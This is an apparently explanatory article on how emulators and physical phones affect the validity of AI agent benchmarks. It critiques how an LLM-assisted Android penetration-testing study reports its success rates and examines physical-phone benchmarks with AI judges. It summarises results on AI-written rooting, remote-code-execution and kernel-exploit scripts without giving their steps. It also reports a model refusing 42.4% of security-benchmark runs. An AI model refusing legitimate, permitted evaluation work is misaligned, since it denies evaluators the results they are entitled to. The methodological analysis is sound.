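# Emulators, Physical Hardware and the External Validity of AI Capability Evaluations

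## What a capability test measures and what a virtual device reproduces

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, and its result is usually the share of tasks the system completes. Many of the systems tested are agents, which are AI models that act in steps on a computer or phone through software that connects them to its controls. The test environment is everything an agent acts on during a test, including the device, operating system, apps, accounts, network and resource limits. For phone tasks, the device is often virtual, meaning a program on a laptop or server that imitates a phone.

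Suppose an agent has to add a meeting to a calendar. On a virtual phone, it opens the app, sets the date, types the title and saves, and the test records a pass. Someone who wants to sell or regulate the agent needs to know whether it would also pass on a customer's phone. That phone runs its maker's version of Android, its calendar syncs with a live account, and a software update may be waiting to install. The pass is evidence about deployment, meaning use outside the test, only to the extent that the virtual phone resembles the real one in the features the task involves. Engineers call the difference between performance in a virtual environment and on physical hardware the sim-to-real gap. An agent may do better on the virtual phone because it is easier to use, or worse because it lacks a part that the task needs.

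### How an agent test runs

The calendar task comes from *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, or standard suite of tests, with 116 tasks across 20 apps, all on a virtual Pixel 6 running Android 13. At the start of each task, the test software sets the phone's clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, puts the apps into a known state and fills the blanks in a written goal, such as the date, title and length of the meeting, with random values.

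The agent then receives an observation, which consists of a screenshot and a structured list of the on-screen elements that Android keeps for accessibility software. It responds by tapping, swiping, typing, or pressing the home or back button, and then receives a new observation. This loop continues until the agent stops or reaches the step limit, which is typically twice the number of steps that human annotators needed. M3A, the agent that Rawles and colleagues built for their own experiments, also compares the screen before and after each action and writes a short summary, which it keeps as memory.

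Marking happens behind the screen. For most tasks the success check reads the phone's own records and looks for the new event in the calendar's database, or the new file in the right folder. Where that is impractical, it inspects what the screen shows. If task $i$ earns a mark $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the success rate over $N$ tasks is simply

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

Most tasks are scored 0 or 1, though a two-part task can earn 0.5. M3A's best result was 30.6%, or about 35.5 points across 116 tasks, compared with 80.0% for people. That result used GPT-4 Turbo, so it doesn't indicate how well current agents perform.

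Scores also vary when the phone stays the same. The same agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% with three different sets of random values, so a gap of a few points between a virtual phone and a physical one could be due to chance.

A success rate describes an agent in a particular setting. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes an "operational context" in its description of the system under test. This context covers the system's settings, tools, budget and, where they matter, hardware and computing conditions. In AndroidWorld, the setting affected the score through the choice of apps and tasks. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and keep their data on the device. When they added a second suite of small web tasks, they dropped twelve of the originals, some because the pages displayed badly or did not suit a touchscreen,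 and others because they needed near real-time interaction, which is hard on an emulator. An agent's score does not measure its performance on the dropped tasks.

### What each kind of environment runs

People use "emulator", "simulator", "container" and "virtual phone" loosely, but the easiest way to distinguish them is by the software each one runs.

A physical device runs the maker's software on the maker's hardware. An emulator imitates a device closely enough to run its operating system, so a virtual phone runs real Android on imitated hardware. A container holds real programs and their files but runs them on the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. It keeps the programs apart from the rest of the machine, and it has no start-up sequence like a phone's. A simulator imitates the visible behaviour of a device or a world without running the original system. An online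 shop written for a benchmark, with product pages and a checkout but no goods to ship, is a simulator in this sense.

The name "Android Emulator" is slightly misleading. Strictly, emulation means translating every instruction written for the phone's processor into instructions for the host's. Linaro's *Run Android using QEMU*, an engineering note from a group that works on software for Arm processors, points out that the Android Emulator can also use virtualization, which runs the phone's code directly on the host's processor, and that this now seems to be its main use. Virtualization requires the two processors to share an instruction set. Phones have Arm processors and many servers do not, so the choice of server affects how closely a virtual phone can match a real one.

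Google designed this stock emulator for app developers. According to Google's Android Developers documentation, it has no virtual Bluetooth, NFC (the short-range radio used for contactless payment) or USB, and users cannot insert a memory card or plug in headphones. A task that depends on any of these cannot be tested fairly on the emulator.

In 2018 Google began work on a second virtual device, Cuttlefish, which stays closer to Android itself. The Android Open Source Project's *Cuttlefish virtual Android devices* promises full fidelity in the framework, the layer of services that apps call on. Cuttlefish differs from a physical phone mainly in the hardware abstraction layer, which connects Android to the physical components, and in any software that uses a maker's custom hardware. Outside those areas, developers should expect equivalent behaviour.

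That promise comes from the people who make it, but a large study has tested it. In *Virtual Device Farms for Mobile App Testing at Scale*, Lin, Qiu and colleagues (2023) worked with the company behind the video app Douyin, which owned 5,918 Android test phones. They gave every phone a virtual twin running Cuttlefish, with the same memory, storage, screen resolution and type of network, and ran ten apps on both. The twins could reproduce 92.4% of the failures that occurred on the physical phones, and 1.8% of the failures on the twins were false alarms.

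Custom hardware mattered less than one would guess, because ordinary apps rarely use it. The makers' own additions to Android were a bigger problem. Vendor-specific system services accounted for 46.2% of the failures that the virtual phones missed and 87.8% of the false alarms. Lin and colleagues could not copy those services to the virtual phones; Xiaomi's, for example, need access to Xiaomi's cloud. Only 1.7% of the physical phones ran Android without a maker's changes.

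That study used a program, not an AI agent, to send streams of taps and swipes and wait for crashes, errors and freezes. The 92.4% figure therefore applies to bugs, and an agent's success rate could carry over between virtual and physical phones better or worse than that. The study does suggest where to look first when results differ between the two.

### Partitions, updates and start-up

Below the apps and the framework lies a part of the phone that most owners never see. Android divides a device's storage into partitions, separate regions that each have their own role. The Android Open Source Project's *Partitions overview* describes more than a dozen, of which these matter most here:

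| Partition | What it holds |
|---|---|
| boot | the kernel |
| system | the main Android software |
| vendor | code specific to the maker's device |
| recovery | a separate image that the phone starts during some updates |
| vbmeta | the information for checking that other partitions are trustworthy |
| radio | software for the radio, on devices that need it |
| userdata | the owner's apps and data |

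The bootloader starts first and decides which operating system may load. Many phones use the A/B scheme, which keeps two sets of the main partitions, called slots, so that an update never overwrites the system in use. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes the sequence. While the phone runs from slot A, a background program marks slot B as unfit to start, writes the new version into it, checks the result, and then makes B the active slot. At the next restart, the bootloader tries B. If B starts properly and passes its checks, the phone marks it as successful and keeps using it. If several attempts fail, the bootloader goes back to A, so the phone still works.

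Phones with this scheme can store the recovery image in another partition and have no recovery partition. A virtual phone without a recovery partition may therefore reproduce one model well and another poorly, so a fair comparison has to specify the phone model.

In verified boot, each stage of start-up checks that the next is intact and genuine before handing over control. The Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot* describes a chain of these checks that runs from a root of trust in the hardware to the bootloader and then to the partitions. Rollback protection also checks the version, so that nobody can quietly reinstall an older system with known flaws. The compatibility rules for Android 9, in the Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity*, require the chain on a device with verified boot to start from a hardware key that nobody can alter. They also require the device to report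 correctly whether its bootloader would let someone replace the system image. A virtual phone has no chip of its own, so whatever serves as that key is normally software on the host.

None of this affects the calendar task, which uses only the apps and the userdata partition, but it matters a great deal for tasks that involve updating, restoring or securing the phone. The virtual devices in one Android security study, which involved such tasks, lacked partitions and a bootloader.

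### Why evaluators use virtual devices

Virtual devices cost less than physical phones and run on hardware that lasts longer. Douyin's company spent more than $1 million on its first collection of phones, while Lin and colleagues put the cost of the virtual one at about $0.2 million, mostly for server rental. Fifteen engineers maintained the phones, compared with four for the virtual devices. Under continuous testing, a phone lasted ten months on average before a serious fault, such as a swollen battery or a worn-out screen, while a server lasts five years or more. Few AI researchers test on that scale, but virtual devices have the same appeal in smaller tests. AndroidWorld needs 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space, and it runs on a laptop.

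Resetting is the advantage of virtual devices most specific to testing agents. An agent leaves behind changes such as half-written notes, altered settings and deleted contacts, and unless the next task starts from a clean state, the results will depend on the order of the tasks. A virtual device can return to a saved snapshot. It also gives the test software full access to files and databases, which AndroidWorld relies on for marking. A phone as shipped normally blocks other programs from an app's private data, so the same checks would have to be rebuilt for a physical phone.

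Agents are also slow. The version of M3A that scored 30.6% averaged two and a half minutes per task, so one pass through the suite on a single device would take nearly five hours. Ten virtual phones running in parallel would finish in about half an hour. Lin and colleagues fitted 5,918 virtual phones onto 395 servers, about fifteen per server.

The remaining reason is safety. An agent that can run any code may damage whatever it can reach. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, describes containers and virtual machines as the usual way to keep an agent from affecting the rest of the system. If an agent on a virtual phone with no live accounts sends a message to the wrong person, the message is not delivered.

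Some of these advantages exist because virtual devices leave out things that real phones have, above all live accounts. This is one reason other researchers have built benchmarks on physical phones. Douyin's testers settled on using both. They test every code change on virtual devices first, then use physical phones before a release.

### Construct, internal and external validity

Whether a score from a virtual phone can be trusted is really several questions, and the social sciences have long had names for them.

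Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is named after. AndroidWorld gives agents a few shortcuts, including a direct command for sending a text message. An agent that uses this command has sent the message, but whether it has shown that it can operate a phone depends on what the score is supposed to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments on people who use AI, uses the term "construct underrepresentation" for a related fault, where the measure covers only part of the ability in question. A suite with no logins is open to that objection if someone presents it as a test of phone use in general.

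Internal validity is the degree to which a result is true of the test itself rather than an artefact of faulty method. If the virtual phone freezes and the marking software records a fail, the result is wrong even as a measure of what the agent can do on that virtual phone. This is an environment failure, a failed run caused by the device, app, account or network rather than by the agent. Chance can also make a result misleading. When Rawles and colleagues ran selected tasks twenty times each, the agent looked incapable of some of them under one fixed set of random values but solved them fairly often when the values varied.

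External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test environment. The term is now part of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to internal validity, external validity and reproducibility in the model evaluations of a full risk assessment, but lighter checks along the way are exempt. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines external validity as an evaluation being "suitably calibrated for results to be used as a proxy" for what the model does outside the test. A company may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs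 from the real-world context, and how diverse it is.

This modest requirement sets no limit on how far a virtual phone may differ from a real one and does not call for a trial on physical hardware. An honest list of differences can count as evidence, but it cannot show how much each difference changes the score.

The boundary between internal and external validity is also less clear than the definitions suggest. An agent might fail to install a system update on a virtual phone because the phone has no second slot. That result shows that the agent failed on this device, but it gives no support to the claim that the agent cannot install updates. The fault could count as a problem of external validity, since a real phone would have had the slot. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives grounds for treating it as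 a problem of internal validity, because it extends that term beyond its usual scope of cause and effect to cover measurement artefacts of any sort. The European glossary also blurs the boundary by counting re-running a test in different environments as a sign of internal validity and a diverse environment as a sign of external validity.

Reproducibility, the remaining item in the European commitment, can conflict with external validity. A test is reproducible if other people can run it under the same conditions and get consistent results, and the surest way to achieve that is to keep every condition fixed. AndroidWorld's stopped clock, frozen app versions and login-free apps all serve that purpose, but each also makes the test differ from a phone in use.

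## Missing partitions and bootloaders in an Android security study

AndroidWorld's frozen clock and login-free apps change how hard a task is, but a missing part of the phone can stop a task from starting. This happened in a third of the results in *Breaking Android with AI* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether language models can automate penetration testing, meaning authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Much of the study concerns rooting, or gaining full administrator access to a phone.

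The study used language models in two stages. A system specialised in penetration testing proposed methods, and a web application the researchers had built passed these to OpenAI's models, which turned them into scripts. A person reviewed each script before it ran on a virtual phone made with Genymotion, an Android emulator. When a script failed, the researchers fed the error logs back to the first system and asked again. The paper does not name the model used in either stage, but it dates from September 2025, so the models are from that year or earlier.

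The main results table covers 15 "features", the paper's word for tasks such as backing up data or exploiting a flaw in an app, on each of four virtual phones, for a total of 60 cells. The study used no physical phone. The table lists four Android versions, each in only one form, rooted or unrooted, but the text is less clear. One passage describes two versions, each in both forms, while another mentions only a rooted Android 11 and an unrooted Android 13.

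| Virtual phone | Worked | Failed | Untestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android 11, rooted | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Android 12, rooted | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Android 13, unrooted | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Android 14, unrooted | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| All four | 34 | 6 | 20 |

The authors entered a reason instead of a result in each untestable cell. Three features could not be tested because the virtual phones had no interface to a bootloader, one because they had no recovery partition, and one because they lacked the A/B scheme. The reasons were the same on every phone, so these five features account for all 20 untestable cells.

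The four columns are nearly identical. Eight features worked on every phone, one failed on every phone, and five were untestable on every phone. Only remote code execution (running an attacker's program on the phone from elsewhere) varied. It worked on the rooted phones and failed on the unrooted ones. The 60 cells therefore hold much less information than 60 independent tests would.

### Three success rates from one table

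A shorter table in the paper summarises nine of the features. Eight have a success rate of 100%, and remote code execution has 50%. The paper gives no overall rate, but with nine features on four phones, these figures amount to 34 successes out of 36. The summary leaves out the five untestable features and kernel-level exploitation, which the full table records as failing on all four phones.

| Cells counted | Worked | Success rate |
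|---|---|---|
| The nine features in the summary table | 34 of 36 | 94% |
| Every cell with a test result | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Every cell in the full table | 34 of 60 | 57% |

The scripts performed equally well in all three rows. Restoring four omitted failures lowers the success rate from 94% to 85%, and adding 20 cells that gave no information about the scripts lowers it to 57%. A reader who sees only the summary table would not know that either group existed.

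AI testers commonly leave out tasks that will not run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research group runs a set of 500 programming tasks, excludes 16 that do not run reliably on its systems. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, though Anthropic later fixed the problems and used all 500. These exclusions are small, and the testers state how many tasks remain. In the Android study, a third of the listed tasks are untestable.

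### Why an untestable task is neither a failure nor a success

A failed cell means that a script could have done something but didn't, whereas an untestable cell reflects a limitation of the virtual phone. A perfect script and a useless one would both have produced an untestable entry, so it is no evidence about the AI. Counting it as a failure blames the AI for the emulator's limitation, and counting it as a success credits the AI with work that never took place.

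What the table does allow is a range. Let $W$ be the number of cells that worked, $F$ the number that failed and $U$ the number that were untestable. Suppose that every tested result would be the same on a physical phone. The success rate $p$ over the full list then lies between the case where every untestable task fails and the case where every one succeeds:

$$\frac{W}{W+F+U} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{W+U}{W+F+U}$$

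With $W=34$, $F=6$ and $U=20$, the range is 34/60 to 54/60, or 57% to 90%. Its width equals the share of untestable tasks, which is 33 percentage points. The same calculation for GPT-5's 23 missing programming tasks gives a width of 4.6 points, so the choice of denominator matters far less in that case.

The assumption that tested results would hold on real hardware is strong, and the study has no data to check it. Each success that would be a failure on real hardware lowers both ends of the range by 1.7 percentage points, and each failure that would be a success raises them by the same amount. Without some assumption about how results carry over, the table puts no limit on the success rate for physical phones.

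The third of the list missing from the virtual phones consisted of tasks that act on start-up and partitions, while most of the remaining tasks act on apps, data and connections. Because the missing tasks are not a random sample, the 85% success rate on the rest is a poor guide to them. It does not justify narrowing the range to a full rate of 85%. Presenting that figure as a score for "rooting Android phones" also creates a problem of construct validity, because the name covers more than the test measured.

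Even 60 may not be the right number for any one real phone, since the Android Open Source Project's *Recovery images* advises against a separate recovery partition on phones with A/B updates. The denominator for each phone model should exclude tasks that do not apply to it. Tasks that apply but that the emulator cannot support should still be counted, and should widen the range.

*Relocate and Emulate* (2026), which studied moving Android's application layer from phones onto an emulator, accounts for failures more carefully. It traces them to four causes: the method for inserting the software, missing code that the software depends on, integrity checks, and the emulator's limited support for 32-bit Arm code and some peripherals. It treats the first three as engineering problems that better methods could reduce, and only the last as an inherent limit of the emulator. Its virtual devices passed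 Android's verified boot checks but failed attestation, in which a device proves its condition to an outside service. Which components are missing therefore depends on the virtual device, and the gaps that Perera and colleagues found apply to Genymotion as they used it, not to emulators in general.

The paper is inconsistent about whether kernel-level exploitation failed or could not be tested, and the difference changes the numbers. The full table records the feature as "Not Worked", but the discussion attributes this to limitations of the emulator, in the same sentence as the bootloader. If the discussion is right, the feature's four cells should count as untestable. The rate among tested cells would then be 34/36, the same 94% as in the summary table, and the top of the range would rise from 90% to 97%. This might explain why the summary table omits the feature, but the paper does not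 give that reason and contains no error logs that could show whether the emulator was the cause.

### What "worked" counted

The results that look solid also have problems, because the paper never defines "worked" for features that presuppose root access. The table lists one feature, a check for root, as working on all four phones, including the two unrooted ones. The paper attributes the failure of remote code execution on those two phones to their lack of root.

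Both statements can be true if "worked" means that the check ran and gave a correct answer. They are hard to reconcile if it means that the script obtained root, unless the phones were reset between tests, which the paper does not report. Under the first reading, the entry tests whether a script can read a phone's status, which is much easier than changing it.

The rooted phones had administrator access, or root, before any script ran. The emulator's maker supplies some virtual phones this way. Genymotion's *Is it possible to un root or hide root* lists Android 11 as rooted in the desktop version, but not Android 12 or later. Genymotion's *Root Access* says users can switch root on for those later versions. Finding root on such a phone may therefore show only how someone configured it, whereas an attacker would have to obtain root on a customer's phone.

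Removing the four root-check cells would lower the rate among tested cells only slightly, from 85% to 83%. This understates the problem because remote code execution also relied on root, according to the paper, and the table does not mark which other features did. A success that depends on starting with administrator access may be real but provide little evidence about a phone whose owner has never had that access.

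Only the two older of the four Android versions were rooted, so root access and Android version also changed together. The study attributes the difference in remote code execution to root access, which is plausible, but stronger defences in the newer versions would have produced the same pattern. Genymotion's settings did not require this pairing, at least for the newer versions.

The number of attempts matters as well. The paper defines its success rate as successful executions divided by total attempts, then never reports the attempts. The only rates in the summary table are 100% and 50%, exactly what one would get by counting each Android version as a single attempt. If so, the evidence for any one cell is thin. When all $n$ of $n$ independent attempts succeed, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at about

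$$\frac{n}{n+3.84}.$$

The lower bound of the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate is 21% after one success in one attempt and 72% after ten in ten. A cell marked "worked" could therefore describe a script that nearly always succeeds or one that usually fails.

Retries make the cells even harder to interpret. Because the AI received failure logs, a success may have come from the first script or from a much later one. The web application also let users modify scripts before running them, and the paper does not report how often they did, so the score reflects the work of both models and people in unknown proportions.

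Missing components may even have affected results that the study did record. Alongside success, it reports a detection rate, the share of attempts that Android's security mechanisms blocked. Eight of the nine features in the summary table are marked "Not Detected". The mechanisms it names include verified boot, which relies on the bootloader, yet the authors found no bootloader partition on these virtual phones. The study does not report which mechanisms were active. Inactive mechanisms cannot detect anything, so these entries are weak evidence that the same scripts would go unnoticed on a real phone.

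### A gap without a measurement

Perera and colleagues conclude that the features they could not test show "the current boundary between emulator-based testing and physical hardware exploitation". This fairly describes where their own test stopped, and they recommend that later studies include physical phones. But measuring the sim-to-real gap requires scores from both an emulator and physical hardware, and they have only emulator scores. Performance on hardware could be better, worse or the same for the 40 tested cells, and the other 20 have no score from either.

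The paper also describes its scripts as "correct and versatile in emulated environments", which is too generous even for emulators, because six of the 40 tested cells failed. All four virtual phones came from one emulator, so the paper's "adaptability score", which gives full marks to a feature that works on every tested version, covers differences between Android versions but not between manufacturers' phones.

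The claim that AI assistance can drastically reduce manual effort has even less support. The abstract describes a comparison between manual and AI-generated methods, but neither table contains a manual result, and the paper reports no working times. The full table shows that AI-written scripts, with human review, completed a range of security tasks on virtual phones in 2025, but how much human work they replaced is unknown.

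### Later studies of Android security

As of early December 2026, no later paper appears to have cited or responded to the study, and Perera and colleagues have published only one version of it. Two studies from 2026 examine related questions with newer models. Neither repeats the experiment, but each is useful for understanding a different part of it.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCybench*, tested five AI coding agents on finding security flaws in 13 Android apps. They wrote 495 automatic checks of conditions that should hold in an app or its server, for example that one user cannot read another's files. Each agent's submission runs in a clean environment, and software then counts it as a success if it has broken at least one condition. They also ran submissions that did nothing, and these set off none of the checks, which rules out one kind of false success, where a check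 is set off without any attack.

The study used 13 apps in the tests that involve a malicious app on the phone, but only 12 in the tests of remote attacks, because one app has no server component. Each agent attempted every task twice, and a success in either run counted. When the agents had only the packaged app and not its source code, the best one succeeded on 7 of 13 apps in the malicious-app tests (53.8%) and 2 of 12 in the remote tests (16.7%). Counting the inapplicable app as a failure would have lowered the second figure to 15.4%.

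Zhang and colleagues classify infrastructure failures separately from security effects, so they don't count a crashed server as a successful attack. Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs, and a refused run counts as unsuccessful unless the agent submitted something that triggered a check, before or after refusing. A low score may therefore reflect unwillingness to do the task rather than a failed attempt or a missing component. The benchmark classifies outcomes more carefully than the 2025 study, but all of its phones were virtual, so it provides no evidence about physical hardware.

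The second study, *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on kernel-level privilege escalation, the same broad category as the feature that failed in every column of the 2025 table. On virtual phones running Cuttlefish, the agent succeeded in 17 of 38 cases, and a separate program that it could not access confirmed each success. The study then repeated every successful case ten times. The median success rate was 90%, but one case succeeded only three times in ten and another only once. Either could have appeared as "worked" in a table with a single attempt per cell.

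Shehada and Qian retested nine of the 17 successful cases on physical Pixel phones, where the agent could adapt its work to the new device, and 12 of 14 trials passed. Both failures involved the same case, which passed on another phone, and they attribute them to differences in timing and scheduling. All nine cases had already succeeded on a virtual phone, so the trials do not show how often cases that fail on a virtual phone would also fail on a real one.

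Several differences could explain the contrast with the four failures of 2025. The later test used a newer model, a different virtual phone product and different cases, and the agent could work on a problem for hours. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes. The later result does show that the earlier failures neither marked a limit on what AI can do in this category nor proved that virtual phones cannot host such tests. It does not fill any of the 20 untestable cells, which concern other parts of the phone.

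## Live apps and accounts on physical phones

A physical phone has the bootloader and partitions that Genymotion's virtual phones lacked, but the groups that have built agent benchmarks on physical phones chose them mainly for the apps they can run. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MobileBench-OL* that emulators often crash, run commercial apps unreliably or do not support logging in, and that some apps will not run on them. Staff at three Chinese companies, Alibaba, Xiaomi and StepFun, published papers on four physical-phone benchmarks between January and July 2026.

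### What live apps add to a task

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (Zhou, Tong et al., 2026) shows an agent from Alibaba carrying out a typical request on a physical phone. The agent takes 27 steps to find an address in a map app, look for the most popular café within a kilometre in a review app, and summarise what the first three posts in a social app recommend. In AndroidWorld, the test software would have planted the data beforehand. In live apps, the most popular café and the first three posts may be different next week, so agents tested on different days face slightly different tasks, and no stored answer stays correct for long.

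The apps change too. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests after two months with the latest app versions and found that the agents' scores changed by no more than 5%. They recommend using the original versions to reproduce a published score, but consider the latest ones good enough for comparing two agents tested at the same time.

Agents on physical phones also face interruptions, such as adverts, permission requests, expired logins, lost connections and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that check that a user is human). In *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, Cao, Duan and colleagues (2026) sorted more than fifty causes of trouble into 14 types. For most of them, including an expired login or a request for a payment password, they want the agent to stop and hand the phone back to its owner. Stopping is then the correct behaviour but leaves the task unfinished, so the test designer has to decide how to score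 it.

Some controls also need fine movement. To set a date on a scrolling wheel, an agent has to swipe, read the new value and adjust the next swipe. Zhou and colleagues observe that in simulated environments an agent can usually type such a value or select it with one tap.

Phones in a test pool still differ somewhat from customers' phones. Before a phone joins the pool, Xiaomi's staff install the apps, log in to the accounts and deal with likely permission prompts. They can also take control of the phone through a browser to renew an expired login. This work keeps the tests running, but it removes some of the interruptions that are a reason to test on physical phones.

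### MobileWorld-Real and the tasks it leaves out

Alibaba's benchmark, MobileWorld-Real, has 409 tasks in 104 apps. People wrote the tasks from everyday needs in seven areas, from shopping and banking to system settings, and the benchmark's developers rate nearly half of the tasks as hard. The writers left necessary information out of some requests so that the agent has to ask for it.

The tasks run on a pool of more than 100 phones with more than 150 apps. A scheduler tracks which phones, apps, accounts and connections are working and sends each task to a suitable phone. If something breaks, it can move the task to another phone, and it stops using the faulty one until someone inspects it. A customer with an unstable phone can't switch phones this way, so the score measures how well agents perform on phones in good working order.

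Zhou and colleagues avoided tasks that depend on a particular past order, shopping cart or bank card, because they could not reliably restore those conditions between runs. This makes the results more stable but reduces coverage. Although MobileWorld-Real includes the apps with logins that AndroidWorld left out, it omits many tasks that depend on an account's history, such as returning something bought last month.

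Wu and colleagues dealt with the same problem differently in MobileBench-OL, which has 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps and runs on three phones with verified accounts. After each round of testing, an agent performs 255 reset tasks that undo earlier changes, for example by switching off a shopping app's mode for older users. More than 90% of the resets succeeded. Changes left by failed resets can affect the next round, and an early task can still affect a later one in the same round because the resets come only at the end.

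Wu and colleagues widened the definition of success for actions that cannot be undone, such as a daily sign-in that the company's server records. A sign-in task passes if the agent presses the button or if the screen already shows that the account has signed in that day. Once one agent has signed in, any agent tested later that day only needs to find the right page.

The best of the 12 agents tested, all built on models from 2025 or earlier, completed 60.97% of the 310 basic tasks but only 15% of the 60 longest ones.

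### Judging a run from the screen

Evaluators cannot read the data of commercial apps, so they cannot use AndroidWorld's database checks on them. MobileBench-OL instead uses written rules about what must appear on the screen and what the agent must press. On 1,080 runs by one agent, the results from these rules matched human reviewers' judgments 97.5% of the time.

MobileWorld-Real instead uses five AI judges, in a system called AutoJudge. Each judge receives the task and the complete run, with every action matched to its screenshot. It then labels the run as a pass, a fail or an environment error (Alibaba's term for an environment failure) and gives a short reason. The majority label decides the result.

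Zhou and colleagues compared AutoJudge with human experts on 666 runs for which the experts had reached a clear verdict. Its verdict matched theirs on 618 runs, or 92.8%.

| AutoJudge's label | Experts: pass | Experts: agent failed | Experts: environment error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 455 | 17 | 1 | 96.2% |
| Fail | 15 | 144 | 9 | 85.7% |
| Environment error | 1 | 5 | 19 | 76.0% |

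AutoJudge passed 18 runs that the experts did not, and did not pass 16 that the experts did. These disagreements nearly cancel out, so the pass rate excluding environment errors is 73.8% by AutoJudge's labels and 73.9% by the experts'. The overall pass rate could therefore be accurate even though one label in fourteen is disputed. Comparisons between agents are less reliable because the table does not separate the agents. If AutoJudge passed one agent's runs too readily, the ranking could change with little effect on the overall rate.

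AutoJudge is weakest at identifying environment errors. Of the 29 that the experts found, it labelled 19 correctly, nine as agent failures and one as a success.

When reviewers looked again at the disagreements, they sided with AutoJudge more often than with the first expert. Zhou and colleagues conclude that 92.8% understates AutoJudge's accuracy. That may be right, but the second review covered only disagreements, so it could not find cases where AutoJudge and the first expert had made the same mistake.

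### Taking environment errors out of the denominator

MobileWorld-Real leaves environment errors out of its success rate. If $P$ runs pass, $F$ fail and $E$ end in an environment error, the published rate and the share of all runs that pass are

$$\frac{P}{P+F} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{P}{P+F+E}.$$

For the 666 runs, AutoJudge's labels give $P=473$, $F=168$ and $E=25$. The first rate is 73.8% and the second is 71.0%.

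The first rate estimates how often an agent succeeds when the app, account and network all work, which makes it the better measure of the agent. The second is closer to what a user would experience, provided that users' phones fail about as often as the test phones do. Alibaba's own agent scored 92.2% on MobileWorld-Real by the first method. If 3.8% of its runs ended in environment errors, as in the sample of 666, it succeeded in about 88.7% of all its runs.

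Like the untestable cells in the Android security study, the excluded runs can be counted as all failures or all successes, which puts the success rate between 71.0% and 74.8%. The range is narrow because there were few environment errors. On a less reliable pool of phones, it could be wide enough to hide the difference between two agents.

Dropping these runs can also change the mix of tasks. Environment errors are probably more common in long tasks, because the connection has more time to drop and the login has more time to expire. If long tasks are also harder, removing the interrupted runs leaves an easier set. An agent that triggers more CAPTCHAs might have more of its runs removed than other agents, and the published scores would then cover different tasks.

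The line between environment errors and agent failures is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues list CAPTCHAs both as a cause of environment errors and as an interruption that counts as an agent failure. The distinction presumably depends on whether the agent could have handled the interruption, for instance by asking a person to take over. A judge who readily blames the environment would remove difficult moments from the test and report a higher score.

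*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a run can count as a failure if the agent never gets past an obstacle. This penalizes the agent for some bad luck, as well as for failing to handle interruptions it should have handled.

### Why Qwen 3.7 Plus failed

Zhou and colleagues also studied why agents fail on physical phones. They reviewed every run that Qwen 3.7 Plus, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, failed on MobileWorld-Real, where it scored 72.7%, and on AndroidDaily, where it scored 79.8%.

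| Main cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| **Limits in carrying out tasks** | **40.3%** |
| Did not find a deeply buried function | 19.5% |
| Repeated an action that had no effect | 14.3% |
| Lost track of finished work | 6.5% |
| **Conditions of real interfaces** | **52.0%** |
| Misread the state of a page | 24.7% |
| Mishandled adverts, paywalls, CAPTCHAs or blank pages | 18.2% |
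| Could not set a wheel, slider or date picker | 9.1% |
| **Other**, such as stopping too early | **7.7%** |

Without a matching breakdown from an emulator, we cannot tell whether the physical phone caused about half of the failures. Qwen 3.7 Plus might have made many of the same mistakes on an emulator. In the largest category, misreading a page, the model typically mistook the grey hint in a search box for typed text and repeatedly tried to delete it. An emulator running the same app would show the same hint. Wheels and sliders are also drawn by software, although Zhou and colleagues call that category of failure "physical widget control".

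Adverts and CAPTCHAs are more likely to be specific to live apps. But the breakdown covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how many successful runs had the same interruptions. Estimating their effect would require comparing the failure rate in runs with an interruption to the rate in similar runs without one. If most runs included an advert and the agent usually closed it, an 18.2% share of failures would reflect occasional lapses, but if adverts were rare, the same share would mean that the agent nearly always failed when one appeared.

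The main categories also overlap. Zhou and colleagues classify repeated actions as a limit of the agent, yet they trace this behaviour to third-party apps in which a tap often has no visible effect. Repeated actions could equally be counted under the conditions of real interfaces, which would raise that category's share from 52.0% to 66.3%. The labels describe where each run went wrong, but most of the failures required both an awkward screen and an agent that handled it badly.

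Zhou and colleagues favor the explanation that simulated environments give models too little practice with such conditions during training. Consistent with this, their own agent trained on physical phones and did much better than Qwen 3.7 Plus. But its training differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show whether the phones made the difference. Models also evidently do not always score lower on physical phones. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 62.3% on MobileWorld, an Alibaba benchmark with virtual phones and different tasks, which is below its score on physical phones.

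A breakdown like this still helps evaluators decide what to test next. Page misreading was the most common cause of failure, and an evaluator could check for it on an emulator with realistic pages. The percentages are rough. Zhou and colleagues do not give the number of failures, but the two scores imply at most about 180, so the 9.1% for wheels and sliders is 16 runs or fewer.

### Two scores for Xiaomi's agent

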